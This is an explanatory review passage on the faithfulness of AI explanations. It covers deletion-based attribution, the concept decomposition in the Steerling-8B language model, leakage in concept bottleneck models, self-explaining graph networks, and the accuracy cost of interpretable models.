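Suppose each film review is one word, either "great" (coded 1) or "dull" (coded −1), and a model should output 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The functions $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = x + 5(1 - x^2)$ both do this perfectly. One way to measure the importance of "great" is to delete it, which changes the input to 0, and subtract the new output from the original. The first function then outputs 0, so "great" has an importance score of $1 - 0 = 1$. The second outputs 5, so the score is $1 - 5 = -4$, as if "great" had counted against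 the film. Ordinary training doesn't rule out the second function, because the training data contains no blank reviews.

The training data can also include reviews with the word blanked out and their labels unchanged. If half of these reviews are positive, the model minimises its squared error on them by outputting 0, the average of 1 and −1. The model learns to treat a blank as "no information", so deleting a word no longer produces an input unlike any in the training data. This removes the ambiguity that affects deletion tests on photographs.

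*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) introduced this approach for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Language models that learn by filling in blanks are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of the words hidden, but a deletion test may hide any share of them. From the start of training, Madsen and colleagues hid anywhere from 5% to 95% of the words.

Training on blanks does not help identify which input a model uses when two inputs carry the same information, like income and postcode in the lender's data. The model would learn to infer a missing income from the postcode, so blanking out income would not change the score even if the model used only income on complete applications. An invented application whose income did not match its postcode would show which one the model uses, but the training data contain no such applications, so the validity condition would exclude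 the most informative test.

### How Steerling-8B is built

The training has four main steps:

1. **Label the text.** A system called Atlas splits documents into short chunks. It uses a language model to tag a sample of them, groups the tags into 33,732 named concepts, and trains an annotator to label the rest.
2. **Train a network to fill in hidden words.** Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blanks. It works through blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the blanks within a block in any order.
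3. **Estimate the concepts.** At each position the network produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. Small additional networks estimate how active each named concept is, and do the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. Every concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers.
4. **Add up the contributions.** The state passed to the final layer is

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

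where $\hat k$ is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its activity, $\hat u$ is the same sum for the unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$ is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so the raw score of any possible next token is the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

The training objective rewards the model for predicting the hidden words and matching the concept labels. It also pushes the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss without duplicating them. The researchers randomly switched off the remainder during training to reduce the model's reliance on it.

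The concept attribution consists of the contributions in this sum. For the input attribution, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients with the blank as the baseline. Training used either a word or a blank, never a mixture, so the model saw only the ends of the path from the blank to the actual word, although Madsen and colleagues say it was trained on the states along that path. Blanking out one word at a time and recording the change in score would avoid this problem.

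Steerling-8B's training-data attribution finds texts whose numerical representations resemble that of the output. Madsen and colleagues say that resemblance does not show that a text caused the output, but that such a search is meaningful if it uses the model's own representation. But a different model encoded the training texts, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's states to match those encodings, so the results depend partly on two other networks.

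### What the exact sum guarantees

Suppose the token "lion" has a score of 5, made up of 2 from a wildlife concept, 0.5 from other named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. If someone deletes the wildlife contribution and holds the rest fixed, the score falls by exactly 2, so the explanation matches the model's behavior exactly for this kind of change.

But that follows from arithmetic, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. $\bar h$ therefore equals $h$ no matter what the concepts are. Anyone could write an ordinary model's hidden state as a sum of arbitrary vectors and a remainder, just as error terms made the local replacement models match perfectly. The sum's value as an explanation depends on how small the remainder is and whether the concepts' names are right. The sum also covers only the last step, so it doesn't explain why the 32 layers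 before that step made the wildlife concept active.

Concepts, including unnamed ones, account for 87.6% of the base model's scores, by a measure that adds up the sizes of the contributions. In the "lion" example, this figure would be 80%, although named concepts contribute only half of the score. A model that relied only on unnamed concepts would get 100%, and people would have to work out after training what those concepts meant.

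Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that deleting the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the concepts carry most of the useful information, though this result also combines named and unnamed concepts. When Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model with no remainder, its accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, where guessing would give 25%.

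Eight people rated how well labels fitted the words typical of 34 concepts. Atlas's labels scored 3.98 out of 5, labels written by other people 3.50, and labels of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. These ratings support the labelling of the text, but they do not test whether the trained model uses the concepts as labelled. To test that, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its vector promotes most, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

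None of the paper's four interpretability measures compares the attributions with those of a post-hoc method. All four require a concept module, so an ordinary model cannot be scored on them. The argument that Steerling-8B's attributions are more faithful than SHAP's for an ordinary model therefore relies on Steerling-8B's design. A direct comparison would require training an otherwise identical model without a concept module on the same data, then measuring how well each model's attributions predict the effects of the same changes.

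The researchers' closest approach to such a test is steering, which adds a concept's vector to the model's internal states and checks whether the text then expresses the concept. They tried 72 concepts after the main training run. A language model rated the concept's presence at 1.07 out of 2 with steering, against 0.91 when the prompt simply described the concept. It rated the quality of the steered text at 0.97, against 1.59 with the description in the prompt and 1.11 with neither steering nor a description. Roughly a third of concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered, a failure they link to less frequent concepts. They attribute these problems to a breach of their own validity condition, since training had never included added concepts. Further training, which included short phases of practice with added concepts, raised the steering scores to 1.25 for presence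 and 1.06 for quality.

### Leakage through concept scores

Steerling-8B extends the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the species from those concepts. The concepts are supposed to explain the prediction because they are the only input to the last step.

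However, the concept scores can carry extra information, a problem called leakage. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. Both scores indicate black wings, but the last step can use the difference between them to tell the species apart. The explanation "it has black wings" then describes the bird correctly but misstates how the model chose between the two species.

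*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\max\{0,\ I(s; y) - I(t; y)\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $s$ is the predicted score, $t$ the true value and $y$ the label. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. If crows and ravens are equally common, the true value reveals nothing about the species because both have black wings, but the predicted score identifies the species, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also uses a version for pairs of concepts, which detects when a concept's score reveals more about another concept than it should.

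A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.0017 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain the prediction.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two more practical tests. One shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image, so if the model still predicts the species well, the information must be getting through some other way. The other replaces the model's concept scores with the true values. In the bird example, 0.91 and 0.97 would both become 1, and the model could no longer distinguish crows from ravens. The paper's own design showed no leakage, but a "label-free" model, which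 learns without human concept labels, leaked strongly.

High accuracy is not evidence that a model uses its concepts as named. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that even random concept vectors usually keep the classes separable if there are enough of them. The number needed is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions in the image representation. Together, the scores on these random vectors preserve nearly all the information in the original representation.

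Some models round every score to yes or no, which prevents the leakage in the bird example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that a popular alternative, giving each concept a richer representation to improve accuracy, tends to increase leakage.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a list omits scales, for instance, a model restricted to it may be unable to recognise reptiles. A leaky model can still respond correctly when an expert corrects its concepts, provided its training includes such corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions.

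This is a good defence of using leaky models for prediction, but a weaker defence of their explanations. A model with strict yes-or-no concepts would confuse crows with ravens, although its last step would use only those concepts. The leaky model identifies more birds correctly, but its explanation omits the information that decided the answer.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say that if a concept called "sports" also encodes gender, its contribution to the score is still correct, but its name is incomplete. A reader who sees only the name would still be misled. Relying on predicted concept scores encourages leakage, so during the main training run they replaced the predictions with the true labels at least half of the time. They phased this out later because new text has no labels. They did not include a leakage score in their four measures, but they did measure the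 overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, which rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

### Self-explaining graph networks

Some networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, mark part of the graph as the explanation while making their prediction. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested several and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

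*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that an explanation can be correct in a minimal sense and still have a faithfulness of zero. Suppose a network labels a molecule toxic if it contains a certain group of atoms, and one molecule contains two copies of the group. An explanation that marks one copy is sufficient, because that copy alone produces the label, but it is not necessary, because the other copy would produce the same label without it. The paper defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero.

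A more direct check is to feed the explanation back into the network. If the marked part contains everything the network used, the network should mark the same part again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing networks often fail this check. But on datasets where people had marked the correct explanation, the failures mainly involved unimportant connections.

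### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A perfectly faithful explanation describes only one model. Many other models may be just as accurate on the same data but make different decisions, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which the same feature had opposite signs in models with nearly identical accuracy, and other work in which advice based on one model failed for another. A borrower who acts on a correct explanation may still be rejected after the lender retrains its model.

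They respond by fixing the list of named concepts, the meaning of a blank and the rule for adding contributions before training starts. Explanations from two training runs then share a vocabulary, but they can still disagree. One run might give "lion" 2 points from wildlife and 1 from Africa, while another might do the reverse. The unnamed concepts would also differ between runs.

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) used 13 features, such as past accuracy and response time, to predict whether pupils would answer questions correctly. Its model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Across retraining runs with different data splits and random seeds, SHAP ranked the features in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.989. But repeating one training procedure explores only a few of the models that could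 be equally accurate.

Rudin sees an advantage in having so many accurate models, because one of them may be simple enough to read. If so, interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

### The cost in accuracy

On tabular data, models built to be explainable often predict almost as well as other models. Padi and colleagues compared XGBoost with four neural networks on two sets of pupils' records. With the same information, XGBoost scored 0.697 and 0.717 and the networks 0.700 and 0.720, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. XGBoost reached 0.777 and 0.786 with all 13 features, so better features mattered more than the type of model. This evidence is indirect because, as Padi and colleagues stress, hundreds of trees are not readable either. They also cite earlier work in which logistic regression, a readable model, matched neural networks on several similar benchmarks. The gap can still be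 large on a particular dataset. Suh and Jha's logic network fell 27 points behind its teacher on pancreatic cancer.

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive language models, which write one token after another, and diffusion language models, each with and without the concept module. The main networks had from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. The models with concepts improved with more computing power at least as fast as those without, and the researchers conclude that the penalty for interpretability is small and does not grow.

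The paper mentions three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the ordinary models used only $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 17. The concept module also made up 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of the largest, which put the small models at a disadvantage and exaggerates how fast models with concepts improve. Steerling-8B used about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations and has no ordinary counterpart, so any estimate of the performance lost by adding concepts at that size is an extrapolation.

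Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8% and ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 45.4% for five comparable models. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different training data, so these gaps cannot be attributed to the concept module alone.
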